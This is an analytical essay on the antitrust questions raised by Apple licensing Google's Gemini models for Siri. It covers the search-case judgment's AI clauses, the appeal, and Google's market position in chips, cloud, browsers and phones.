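The direction of the payment matters as well as its size. When Google pays for a default, a rival has to outbid it, and the court found that no rival could. To win a contract that Apple pays for, a rival has to offer a better or cheaper model, which is how competition is supposed to work. However, a low price can have some of the same effect as a payment. If Google charged $1 billion for something that Anthropic would sell for $3 billion (an invented figure), Apple would be $2 billion better off with Google, just as if Google had charged $3 billion and paid $2 billion back. US courts seldom object to low prices, because buyers benefit from them. To find a low price illegal, they usually require proof that the seller priced below its own costs and could expect to recover the loss later. There is no public evidence of either here.

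Whether the deal shuts out rivals depends mainly on whether it is exclusive. Under the search default deal, Apple risked losing the whole payment if it tried another default. If the Gemini deal is non-exclusive, Apple could use Anthropic's models for coding and OpenAI's for images, and pay Google for the rest. OpenAI has also kept its place in Siri. The companies that didn't win the contract lost one very large customer, but they can still reach iPhone owners through their apps.

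Apple created the barrier that rivals face on the iPhone. The parts of Siri that a downloaded assistant cannot easily match, such as the view of the screen and the index of personal messages, belong to Apple's software. They would favor Siri just as much if its model came from Anthropic. In principle, Apple could use Extensions to open Siri to the Gemini assistant under Google's own name. Google would then have a visible place on the iPhone and could learn from what people asked Gemini, neither of which the present deal provides. Claude and perhaps Grok would have the same opportunity.

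### Apple's reasons to build its own model

Google's payments discouraged Apple from building a search engine because Apple would have gained only if its own search revenue, less the cost of running the engine, exceeded what Google was paying:

R − C > P

With Apple's estimate of $6 billion a year for C and the 2022 payment of about $20 billion for P, Apple would have needed some $26 billion a year in search revenue before it gained anything. For an AI model the sum is different. Apple should build its own if the extra cost of doing so is less than the fee it would save plus whatever independence is worth to it:

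C < F + V

Here F is the fee of about $1 billion and V is the value of not depending on a competitor. A larger payment from Google in the first case gives Apple less reason to build its own product, while a larger payment to Google in the second gives it more reason to do so. Apple loses no income by leaving Gemini, so the Gemini deal lacks the particular mechanism that the court condemned.

Apple may still decide not to build a frontier model. The leading AI companies spend many billions of dollars a year on theirs, more than the $1 billion fee Apple would save. Apple also has less reason to match Gemini if it gets cheaper and better. Manufacturers make the same kind of decision when they buy a part instead of making it. But the result could resemble search, with one of the few companies rich enough to challenge Google choosing to be its customer.

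Apple has so far continued to build its own AI technology. It designed the method that lets a 20-billion-parameter model run on a phone, and it runs four of its five models on its own chips. It is also closer to having a search engine than it was when Google's payments discouraged it from building one. MacRumors' *LLM Siri With 'World Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026* (2025) reported that some Apple executives called the planned web search tool an "answer engine", and that Apple might later bring it to Safari. If that happened, the Gemini deal would have helped Apple enter the search business, which the search default deal had kept it out of.

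Apple depends most on Google for Cloud Pro, the model at the top of its range, because it relies on Google for both the technology and the machines. Cloud Pro handles Apple's most demanding work, including tasks in which the assistant uses other software on a person's behalf, and most of the industry expects this work to grow. Apple may also need Google again for its smaller models, since a model refined with Gemini's outputs in 2026 will fall behind unless Apple refines its successor with something newer.

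### A repeat of search, or an ordinary purchase

Gemini can be seen as one more component that Apple buys from a competitor. Samsung makes screens for the iPhone while selling rival phones, and nobody concludes that it controls the iPhone. Apple pays for Gemini, puts its own brand on it, keeps users' data from Google and can switch suppliers when the contract ends. Most of what Apple and Google have published supports this reading.

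People who think the deal repeats what happened in search can point out that a screen does not determine what users are told, and that Google competes with Apple, the customer it is supplying. Welch (2026) wrote in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* that Apple hoped at least to match what Gemini could already do on Android phones from Samsung and Google. Google might keep its best technology for its own phones, or raise the price once Apple had no team capable of replacing Gemini. Neither is publicly known to have happened, and Apple has built the kind of exit options a company would want if it expected either. Apple's privacy system does not reduce these risks, because they do not depend on Google getting data or advertising from Siri.

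On the public evidence, the Gemini deal looks much more like a purchase than like the deal that made Google the default search engine on Apple's devices. It lacks the flow of data, the advertising revenue and the payment for exclusivity, which together caused most of the harm in search. It may have the same effect on Apple's ambitions as the search deal, but that will take years to show.

The undisclosed terms could still change this assessment, especially if they link the Gemini and search agreements. Gurman reported only that the search relationship had made Google more attractive financially, which might just mean that the companies already knew how to do business together. But if Google lowered Gemini's price to protect its place in Safari, Apple would be getting its AI partly in exchange for keeping Google as the default search engine, and the $1 billion fee couldn't be judged as the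 price of an ordinary component.

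## What the search judgment allows Google to do with Gemini

Apple and Google have kept the terms of the Gemini deal private, but a court order limits some of them. On December 5, 2025, Judge Mehta entered the final judgment in the search case, 38 days before the companies announced the deal. The judgment restricts how Google may distribute its AI products as well as its search engine, and one clause names Siri.

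### Why a search case came to cover AI

Generative AI hardly came up at the 2023 trial. By the time Mehta held a hearing on remedies in 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they might once have typed into Google. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote that September, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). He thought chatbots might become serious competitors to search engines but were not yet close to replacing them. An Apple executive had testified that AI companies could threaten Google more in the coming years than its existing search rivals did, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

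Mehta saw less need for drastic remedies because Google now faced a real threat from chatbots. But he also worried that Google would protect itself from them as it had from Bing, by securing default placement. In the opinion he issued with the judgment, he insisted that Google must not repeat its illegal conduct with its AI products.

Google objected that nobody had proved it broke the law with AI or had market power in AI. Mehta answered that a court may forbid conduct of the same type as the original violation, even if the product is different. He relied on the Microsoft litigation, in which the trial court had extended its order to newer technologies that could threaten Windows much as web browsers once had.

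Google accepted some limits on its AI contracts, and by the autumn of 2025 the argument was mostly about how strict they should be. Google's draft would have let it license Google Maps only to phone makers that also distributed Gemini, but would have barred it from setting the same condition for Search or Chrome. Mehta called the difference a "semantic head fake" and applied the stricter rule to AI too. Google's lawyers also said that Microsoft set such conditions for its assistant, Copilot. Mehta had seen no evidence of that, and he said the remedies were meant to help others compete with Google, not to keep Google on equal terms with them.

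### What Mehta ordered and what he refused

The judgment took effect in early February 2026 and lasts six years unless the court ends it early or extends it. Google may still pay Samsung to install the Gemini app on its phones, but not to leave ChatGPT off them. It also may not withhold the Play Store, Android's main app store, from Samsung for declining Gemini. These bans cover unwritten conditions too. Google had wanted them to cover only written agreements, but Mehta thought a refusal to deal could do as much harm as a signed promise.

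He also wanted to reduce the data advantage Google had gained from its exclusive contracts. Google must give approved competitors a one-time copy of some basic information from its web index, such as each page's address, when Google last visited it and its spam score. It must also share, at least twice, the user-behavior data it uses to build two of its search systems. Google can charge only what it costs to provide the data, and it can keep its algorithms secret.

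Competitors need time to make use of such data, so for five years they can also license Google's search results and text ads and show them to their users. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its American queries. The limit then falls, to push competitors to build their own search technology.

AI companies can apply for all of this. They have to meet security standards and show that they plan to offer search or a product that competes with it, and they may use the data to improve a chatbot. Mehta said OpenAI would have no difficulty keeping its approval.

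The Justice Department and the states that sued with it had asked for much more. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome because he did not think the evidence linked the illegal contracts closely enough to Google's monopoly, and the standard he used requires stronger proof of that link for more drastic remedies. He also rejected a proposal that might later have forced Google to sell Android, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

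He also refused to require choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine. The screens might not have changed much, since hardly any Google users picked Bing when Allcott and colleagues asked them to choose.

Mehta seems to have found the payment ban harder to reject. He thought it could bring a "much-needed thaw" to the search market, and he recognized that without it distributors would tend to stay with Google because Google could pay more. But a ban would take money from Apple, Mozilla, Samsung and others, and he feared that browsers and phones might become worse or more expensive as a result. He could not be certain of this, but he considered the risk enough to refuse the ban. He also cited a study suggesting that a ban would greatly reduce Google's market share while leaving consumers worse off, since most currently prefer Google.

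Mehta found the payments "more palatable" than he had in 2024 because AI companies were in a better financial position to compete with Google than existing search engines were. He said he would reconsider a ban if his other remedies did not restore competition.

### The Apple clause and the one-year limit

Under Clause III.M of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), Google may reward Apple for making Google Search or a Google AI product the default in one place, but it can't make the reward depend on what Apple chooses anywhere else. The clause names Safari, Siri, Apple's Spotlight search tool and the private modes within them. If Apple made ChatGPT the default assistant in Siri, for example, Google could not respond by cutting what it pays for Safari searches. Apple may also choose different defaults on different devices, including two iPhones of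 the same model. Any default agreement must expire after one year and leave Apple free to promote Google's rivals.

The government had originally asked for a weaker clause because its lawyers had understood Mehta's September opinion to mean that Google could buy, for example, the standard Safari default on every iPhone in the country. At a hearing in October, Mehta told them he had not intended to treat Apple more leniently than the makers of Android phones. They called this "welcome news" and rewrote the clause.

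Clause III.K limits a wider range of contracts to one year. The wording is awkward, but it appears to cover any agreement that requires a company to distribute, display, use or license certain Google products, or that makes anything of value depend on its doing so. The products include the Google search app, Chrome and any "Google GenAI Product". The clause applies to new agreements and to those Google signed before the judgment and still maintains.

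Google had proposed multiyear contracts that its partners could leave each year without a penalty. Mehta refused because trial evidence showed that partners usually renewed with Google without seriously considering anyone else. With a fixed end date, competitors would know when to prepare a bid. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) pointed out that this could especially help generative AI companies. The ruling also means that Apple and Google can no longer rely on their options to extend the search default deal to 2031.

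Three definitions determine how far these clauses apply to Gemini. A GenAI Product is any software, service or feature that uses generative AI and "has among its principal functions answering information-seeking prompts" on many subjects using public information. A Google GenAI Product is one "offered by Google", and the judgment gives the Gemini app as an example. Consideration is "anything of value", including money, favorable licensing terms and technical support.

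The first definition is a compromise. The government wanted to include everything that uses generative AI, which Mehta thought would have covered features of Gmail and Google Photos that have nothing to do with search. Google wanted narrower terms, which Mehta rejected because they could have left out AI products other than Gemini and Google Assistant, or anything that was not strictly a mobile app for the public.

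### Does the judgment cover the Gemini deal?

Siri AI is almost certainly a GenAI Product, since it answers general questions from the web. The one-year limit depends on whether any part of it is a *Google* GenAI Product, which is harder to say.

Google could argue that Apple is the company offering the product, since Apple designed Siri AI, sells it under its own name and decides what it does. The definition also distinguishes a product from the "capabilities or models" it uses, so a model that Google supplies for someone else's assistant would not be a product. Finally, clause III.M is about defaults, and no setting lets users replace Siri's underlying model with Claude.

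On the other hand, the definition covers a "service" or a "functionality" as well as an app, and Mehta deliberately refused to limit it to apps for the public. Google offers its Gemini models to other businesses, and answering general questions is one of their main functions. The argument is strongest for Cloud Pro, because it runs in Google's data centers. The argument also fits Mehta's reasons for the one-year limit. If Anthropic can't compete to supply Siri until a multi-year contract ends, it is in much the same position as a search engine waiting for the Safari default to come up for renewal.

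Mehta wrote these clauses for a market in which Google pays for placement, but Apple reportedly pays Google for Gemini. The clauses may still apply, because consideration can take forms other than a direct payment. Google has given Apple engineering help and may have given it a favorable price. If Google offered either in exchange for a place in Siri, a court could treat it as something of value given for the use of a Google product.

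But this argument may apply too broadly. Every supplier gives its customers something of value, and many offer a discount for a long commitment. If ordinary terms like these counted, Google might be unable to sell Gemini to any American company for more than a year at a time. Mehta probably did not intend that. The clause makes more sense if it covers only benefits beyond what a customer would normally get for its money.

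If the one-year limit applies, a multi-year deal violates it even if Apple can leave every year, because Mehta rejected that arrangement. Yet Apple and Google called their collaboration "multi-year" in a public statement a few weeks after he ruled. Presumably their lawyers either believed that the limit did not apply or put any terms it covered into a separate one-year agreement.

On the public facts, Google has the better argument. The government asked Mehta for a general ban on exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search and AI products, partly to catch deals that nobody had foreseen. He refused because an order must state precisely what a company may not do. For the same reason, courts generally hold a company in contempt only for disobeying a clear instruction, and the judgment contains none about licensing a model to Apple.

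However, slightly different terms could change the answer. The table applies the clauses to some arrangements that Apple and Google might have made. Only the sale is publicly known.

| Arrangement | Clause | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Google sells Apple the technology behind Siri on ordinary terms, and Apple may use other suppliers | III.K, III.M | Lawful, even for several years |
| Google pays Apple to make the Gemini assistant the default within Siri | III.K, III.M | Lawful for one year at a time |
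| Google charges less for Gemini if Apple keeps Google as the default in Safari | III.M | Lawful for one year at a time, but not in a multi-year contract |
| Google charges less if Apple keeps ChatGPT and Claude out of Siri | III.G | Unlawful |
| Google charges less if Apple puts no other company's model behind Siri | III.G | Unclear |

Gurman's report left open the possibility that the companies tied the price of Gemini to Google's position as the default search engine in Safari. If they did, they would have to renegotiate that arrangement every year, and Google could not demand to be the default on all Apple devices in return.

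The definition that probably protects the Gemini deal also makes the last arrangement in the table unclear. Clause III.G forbids Google from rewarding a phone maker for avoiding a rival's AI product. But if Gemini is not a product when it works behind Siri, Claude presumably would not be one either. Google would escape the one-year limit, and Anthropic could lose the protection it would most want as a supplier. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply, but someone would have to prove harm to competition from scratch.

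Apple, Google, the Justice Department and Mehta do not appear to have said publicly whether the judgment covers the deal, and the legal commentary is tentative. Vanderbilt Law School's *Would Exclusive Agreements to Integrate Google's Gemini into iPhones* called it "not farfetched" that the deal would comply, but said its structure was unclear. The Bloomberg Law commentary *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech's Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) called the deal "uncomfortably familiar" and compared it with the 2016 search agreement. The comparison is a fair warning about the power of defaults, but whether the deal violates the order depends on the order's wording and the contract's terms.

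The government can find out those terms because the judgment lets it demand Google's contracts and question its executives. Competitors can complain to Google, the government or a technical committee of experts that helps enforce the judgment, and the committee may keep a complainant's name secret. A company such as xAI could therefore have complained already without the public knowing. But only the government and the states can take a violation to court, so such a company could not enforce the judgment itself.

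### The appeal

Both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Google filed its opening brief in May 2026, asking the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central argument, that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". If Google wins on this point, it will probably be free of the whole judgment, including the clauses on Siri and AI.

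Google also challenges the remedies separately from the liability ruling. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google argues that Mehta should have restored only the ground that rivals would have gained without the illegal contracts. The government responds, as it does on liability, that the law does not require reconstructing what would have happened without those contracts. It adds that Google's own expert acknowledged at the remedies hearing that nobody was going to produce such a reconstruction in this case.

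Google bases its objection to including AI in the remedy on the Microsoft litigation. Google accepts that a remedy can cover products outside the monopolized market if this restores competition inside it. But it says the software covered in Microsoft's case could have helped rival operating systems compete with Windows, while chatbots do not help other search engines compete with Google. The government answers that chatbots can direct people to a search engine, as Microsoft's Copilot might do for Bing. It argues that the case for including AI is stronger than it was for the software in Microsoft's case, because chatbots can also take searches from Google directly.

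The government seems to have the stronger argument, particularly on contracts. Google proposed applying the contract restrictions to AI, so it can't easily call them improper now. Its objection to sharing search data with AI companies is stronger, because it did not propose that. Even if Google won on data sharing, the limits on what it can offer Apple for a Gemini default might well stay in place.

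The government supports most of the judgment but wants the appeals court to reopen the question of a payment ban. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported the request in July. In a separate brief, the states warned that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

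The government relies mainly on *United States v. du Pont*, a 1961 Supreme Court decision about a chemical company that had illegally acquired stock. The trial judge had chosen a mild remedy because making du Pont sell the stock would have hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court ruled that a judge must first make sure a remedy will restore competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing between effective remedies.

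Mehta refused the payment ban because it might harm phone makers and browser developers. The government argues that he should first have decided whether competition could recover while the payments continued. He had found that the money gave Apple a reason to stay out of search even without exclusivity, yet his judgment lets Google keep paying it. The government also invokes a rule from *du Pont* that judges should resolve doubts about a remedy in the government's favor. Mehta followed that rule when he settled the wording of the judgment, but on the payment ban he let doubts about possible side effects count against the government.

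This is a serious argument, since Mehta admitted that allowing the payments could weaken his other remedies. But appeals courts usually give trial judges a lot of freedom in choosing remedies, and Mehta explained why he expected AI companies to compete for placement. In weighing hardship, he relied on *Ginsburg v. InBev*, an appeals court decision in a private lawsuit over a beer merger. The government says private cases like that one do not govern its own lawsuits. It is asking the D.C. Circuit only to send the question back to Mehta under the test it considers correct. If the court does so, he could order a complete ban, consider a partial one or explain why neither is necessary.

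Both Mehta and the government think AI could challenge Google in search, but they disagree about what that means for the payments. Mehta hoped that well-funded AI companies would bid for defaults and that Google would not outbid them. The government fears that Google will use its search profits to outbid them while their chatbots are still getting established. It says that by the time Mehta reconsidered, it might be too late for them to compete.

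The Gemini deal partly supports Mehta's hope, because several AI companies were in contention to supply Siri and Apple is paying the winner. But it is weak evidence about whether any of Google's rivals could outbid it for the Safari default, which involves much larger payments.

A payment ban would not stop Apple from buying Gemini, but Apple would lose its search income from Google and have more reason to turn Siri's web search into a search business of its own. Google might want to offer Apple a discount on Gemini to replace that income. A ban would have to cover such discounts, or Google could use them to keep paying for the Safari default.

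Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides had asked for oral argument as early as December 9. The court had not scheduled it when the government filed the final version of its brief on October 21, and no date appears to have become public by early December. In the trial court, the parties are still fighting over how to carry out the remedies. Google has accused the government of demanding more than Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. If the appeals court sends the payment ban back to Mehta, Apple and Google will probably have renewed the Safari agreement at least once more before he decides.

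## How Android, Chrome and search add to Google's position in AI

Musk's only stated reason for objecting to the Gemini deal was that Google already has Android and Chrome. Both let Google offer an AI product to people who weren't looking for one. Google also has a search engine, a cloud business, its own AI chips and a stake in Anthropic. Search probably helps Gemini more than either product Musk named.

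A company with so many parts of the AI business can use them to reach users at lower cost than its rivals, which competition law generally favors. It can also use them to raise its rivals' costs, which is more suspect under the law. The table shows how Google might do each.

| What Google controls | How it can help Gemini | How it can make things harder for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Google designs its own and pays less of Nvidia's markup | Rivals that want an alternative to Nvidia may have to buy from a competitor |
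| Cloud | Gemini runs in data centers that other customers help pay for | Google decides whom to serve first when computing is scarce |
| Models | One family of models serves all of Google's products | Google can use advertising profits to keep Gemini's price low |
| Search | Gemini's answers appear above the links | People who already have an answer have less reason to open ChatGPT |
| Chrome | Gemini is available next to the page someone is reading | Rivals must persuade people to install something else |
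| Android | Gemini can be the assistant a new phone starts with | Rivals must win the default from phone makers or do without it |

### Phones, browsers and search pages

Android phones made up 74 percent of smartphones sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, and iPhones 21 percent, according to *Q3 2026 Highlights* from Counterpoint Research, which sells research to the phone industry. In the United States, the iPhone led by 54 percent to 46. StatCounter, which measures web traffic rather than sales, put Android at 68.5 percent and iOS at 31.3 percent for January to September, according to MobiLoud, a company that builds mobile apps. Android's share overstates Google's reach on either measure, because Android phones sold in China generally come without Google's apps.

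Google also pays for Gemini's position on some Android phones. *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026), from the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement, said that Google was paying Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones. That arrangement is much closer to the search default deal than Apple's Gemini deal is, because Google is paying a phone maker to feature Google's own product. If Musk was worried about Google paying for a place on phones, Samsung was a better example than Apple.

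Chrome accounted for 68.6 percent of human web traffic in the third quarter of 2026 and Safari for 17.8 percent, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). The figures come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and they count page requests rather than people. TechnologyChecker's analyst uses such data to build sales lists, which gives him no obvious reason to favor Google.

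Over four weeks in the summer, Chrome had 93 percent of traffic on Android, where it is usually the default, but only 25 percent on iPhones. On Windows it had 69 percent, against 20 percent for Microsoft's Edge, the default there, and on Macs it had more traffic than Apple's Safari. Most people with Chrome on a computer therefore installed it themselves, and it is hard to call that an unfair advantage. But Google can now add Gemini to the browser without having to win those users again.

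Gemini reaches people even more easily through Google Search, where they see its output without having chosen an AI product. Since 2024 Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by Gemini, above many of its results. The market research firm Similarweb found them on 43.1 percent of Google searches in May 2026. Adthena, which sells data to search advertisers, found them on only 18 percent of American searches and 23 percent of British ones in June, and nobody has explained the difference, according to PPC Land. AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works more like a chatbot, had more than a billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

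AI Overviews do not seem to have hurt Google's business so far, even though they can answer questions before anyone clicks an ad. PPC Land described a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users in which clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8 percent when an AI Overview appeared, while clicks on ads stayed flat. Google's revenue from search and related products rose 12 percent to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google can offer Gemini for free on its most profitable page and still earn more from that page than it did a year ago.

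The Gemini app has also caught up with ChatGPT, by the companies' own counts. OpenAI announced in early August that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users, and Google announced the same for Gemini five days later. Alphabet repeated the figure in October, when the app had gained 350 million users in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI often publishes weekly figures instead, which are not directly comparable with monthly ones. Equal monthly totals also do not mean equal use, because someone who opened an app once counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

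### Selling to competitors

Google is less dominant in AI chips and cloud computing than in search. Nvidia sells between 80 and more than 90 percent of AI chips, according to estimates reported by PPC Land. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take about two-thirds of the world's cloud revenue, but Google's share is only 15 percent. However, Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua, and the unit's operating profit tripled. Google has also begun selling its TPU chips to outside customers, after years of keeping them for its own data centers.

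Some of that money comes from Gemini's competitors. Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers of computing power, and Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, according to the American Economic Liberties Project. In June 2026 Anthropic raised $34.5 billion in debt to pay for chips that Google developed, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026). OpenAI now also uses Google Cloud, alongside other providers.

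These ties would have reduced Google's loss if Apple had chosen Anthropic. Google would have gained as an investor and probably sold some of the computing needed to run the service. The technology policy specialists Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer think such ties weaken competition, because Google profits whichever company wins. The ties also give Google less reason to harm its rivals, since a struggling Anthropic would be worth less to it as an investment and as a customer.

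Google could still charge its rivals more or make them wait. The American Economic Liberties Project noted that Meta had used Gemini so heavily that Google imposed caps. The caps show that Google can ration a competitor's access, but it might have imposed them simply because computing was scarce. Rolfes estimated in July that customers had already claimed about 98 percent of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. Anthropic also buys computing from Amazon, so it would be less exposed if Google raised its prices or delayed its access.

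### How concentrated the supply of models is

Ramzanali and Thayer told the appeals court that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88 percent of the revenue from model APIs, the connections through which other companies' software uses an AI model. The figure comes from *2025* (2025), a report on business spending by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo surveyed 495 American executives in November 2025 and adjusted their answers using the size of each company's AI workload and published financial results. Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21.

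Those shares are enough to estimate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

Many smaller companies share the other 12 percent. They would add almost nothing if they were all tiny, and 144 points if they were a single firm, so the index is between 2,770 and 2,914. That is well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines. However, Google is only the third-largest supplier and contributes about a sixth of the total.

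High concentration has not kept the market leader from losing share. In 2023 OpenAI had 50 percent of the market, Anthropic 12 and Google 7, so the concentration index was at least 2,693. Two years later the index was still high, but OpenAI had lost nearly half its share and Anthropic had more than tripled its own. If shares in search had shifted that much, there would have been no search antitrust case.

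The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz disagrees with Menlo about who is ahead. In *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, it estimated that OpenAI had about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's survey favors a company it partly owns. The two surveys also covered different customers and may have counted different kinds of spending. A 56 percent share for OpenAI would alone add 3,136 points to the index, so the market is highly concentrated by either estimate.

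On Menlo's figures, a $1 billion payment from Apple to Google would have made the 2025 market slightly more even. Menlo estimated that companies spent $12.5 billion on model APIs that year. Another $1 billion would have raised Google's share from 21 to about 27 percent, but because Google was smaller than the two leaders, the three companies' part of the index would have fallen from 2,770 to about 2,720. The market has since grown so much that Apple's $1 billion would barely change the shares today. By July 2026 Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year, according to Rolfes.

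### Whether Siri counts as Apple's or Google's

The index could move much more in the market for assistants, depending on which company Siri's requests are counted under. There are no reliable figures for how much people use each assistant, so the numbers here are invented. In this example, of every 100 requests people make to assistants, ChatGPT receives 40, the Gemini app 25, Siri 20, and three smaller assistants 5 each. One in five Siri requests goes to Cloud Pro, the Apple model that runs in Google's data centers.

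| How the requests to Siri count | Google's share | Apple's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as Apple's | 25% | 20% | 2,700 |
| Only Cloud Pro requests as Google's | 29% | 16% | 2,772 |
| All as Google's | 45% | 0% | 3,700 |

Under the guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves the market highly concentrated. If Google had bought Siri, the index would have risen by 1,000 points on the invented figures, and the agencies would almost certainly have objected. If Google gained only the Cloud Pro requests, the index would rise by 72 points. The deal is not a merger, so these results have no legal effect. But Google can appear to be the largest or second-largest company in this market, depending on which Siri requests are counted as its own, even if no user changes what they do.

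Apple runs the assistant, so Siri should count as Apple's if the concern is who controls the customer, but it might count as Google's if the concern is a shared weakness. If Gemini had a subtle political bias or a security flaw, for example, distillation could pass some of it on to Apple's models, and people might encounter the same problem on iPhones, Android phones and Google's search page. Apple trains and tests its own models and might catch it, but switching from Android to an iPhone would no longer guarantee a wholly independent source of answers.

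The most reasonable version of Musk's argument about Android is that Google now builds the AI models for Android and helps build Apple's. Before the deal, the two companies developed their phones' AI features largely separately. The overlap is smaller than phone market shares suggest, since most of Apple's devices cannot run Siri AI and many Android phones do not use Gemini. Still, a person who wants a built-in assistant with no connection to Google has fewer options.

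### The argument that search built Gemini

In August 2026 several groups that were not parties to the search case filed briefs telling the appeals court that Google was already turning its search monopoly into power over AI. Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, and Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, wrote one of the briefs and summarized it in an article. They filed as a bipartisan pair and in a personal capacity.

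By the end of 2012, search profits were paying for Google Brain, a ten-person AI team, and the thousands of chips it used. Google bought the startup of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for $44 million in 2013 and the research company DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. In 2017, eight Google employees published the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models. ChatGPT surprised Google in 2022, but the company could add its own AI to a search page that billions of people already used.

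Ramzanali and Thayer conclude that Mehta was wrong to rely on chatbots to restrain Google's search monopoly, because money from the monopoly had paid for one of the leading chatbots. They also borrow an analogy from the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta. If the only supermarket in town starts selling pet food, it now competes with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries.

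The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* (2026) puts more weight on what has happened since the ruling. The group says Gemini's share of consumer chatbot use rose from 7 percent in December 2024 to nearly 30 percent, while Google's share of search showed no sign of shrinking. It wants the court to ban Google's default payments for both search and AI, and to have Mehta reconsider a sale of Chrome. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* describes a brief whose author similarly warned of the moment when "today's search monopoly becomes tomorrow's AI monopoly".

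The argument about distribution is more convincing than the one about history. Google's early AI purchases were small for a company of its size, and it could probably have afforded them without breaking the law. Much of its profit presumably came from a product people liked, as the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests. Google also published the transformer openly, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

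Google's current spending is harder to separate from search. Alphabet can pay for data centers and price cuts out of its operating profit, which was $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on investors and lenders. Rolfes thought Google was the competitor other AI companies should fear most, because it had a leading model, advertising profits, its own chips, and products it could use to distribute the model.

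But OpenAI and Anthropic have grown enormously without those advantages. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users without a phone operating system or a dominant browser or search engine. Anthropic became the leading supplier to American businesses, by Menlo's count, mostly because programmers liked its models. Menlo also found that startups earned 63 percent of business spending on AI applications. Its best example is Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX has since bought. Cursor took customers from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, even though Copilot came first and Microsoft had far better distribution.

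Businesses, however, are a weaker test of the argument than consumers, because they compare models, measure the results and can use several at once, while a consumer may never compare them. Rolfes expected distribution to decide the consumer market, because people do not switch assistants over a difference they cannot notice. The American Economic Liberties Project adds that Anthropic and Meta have pulled back from competing for consumers, which leaves ChatGPT as Gemini's only rival of similar size.

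Nobody has measured how much of Gemini's rise came from distribution and how much from better technology. Even Ramzanali and Thayer called Gemini 3, released in November 2025, "surprisingly capable". But the app already had about 650 million monthly users in October, so a good part of its growth came before that release. An experiment that started some people on Gemini and others on ChatGPT, similar to the one Allcott and colleagues ran on search, could help settle the question.

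The critics are less persuasive about Apple. Ramzanali and Thayer describe the Gemini deal as "same tactic, same companies, same objectives: buy distribution before rivals can", but Apple is reportedly the buyer. The American Economic Liberties Project responds by combining the search and Gemini agreements. Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year and gets back $1 billion, so on balance it may be subsidizing Apple's use of Gemini. That would be a serious charge if the agreements depended on each other, but no public evidence shows that they do. Without such a link, the net payment matters no more than if Apple had spent the same search income on AI from Anthropic.

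Google has supporters in the appeal too. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally opposes expansive regulation of business, shares Google's objection that the search judgment reaches AI markets where no court had found a violation. The same objection applies to the critics' claims, even if they are right about where the market is heading. The list at the front of the U.S. Department of Justice's brief shows that OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple and Samsung also filed briefs, and it includes none of Musk's companies.

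### A commodity, or something Apple could not make

Three days after the deal, Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, published *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus* (2026). He asked whether Apple had bought from Google because AI models were becoming a commodity, with one supplier's product about as good as another's, or because Apple could not compete. Musk's post did not address this question.

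If models are a commodity, Apple was sensible to buy one for $1 billion a year and work on other things. Google would then have little power over Apple, and most of the profit would go to whoever controls the device, the assistant or the user's data. Kshirsagar thought this would make the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centers look badly spent. It would also push Google, Microsoft and Amazon to make money from applications, competing with the developers who buy their models.

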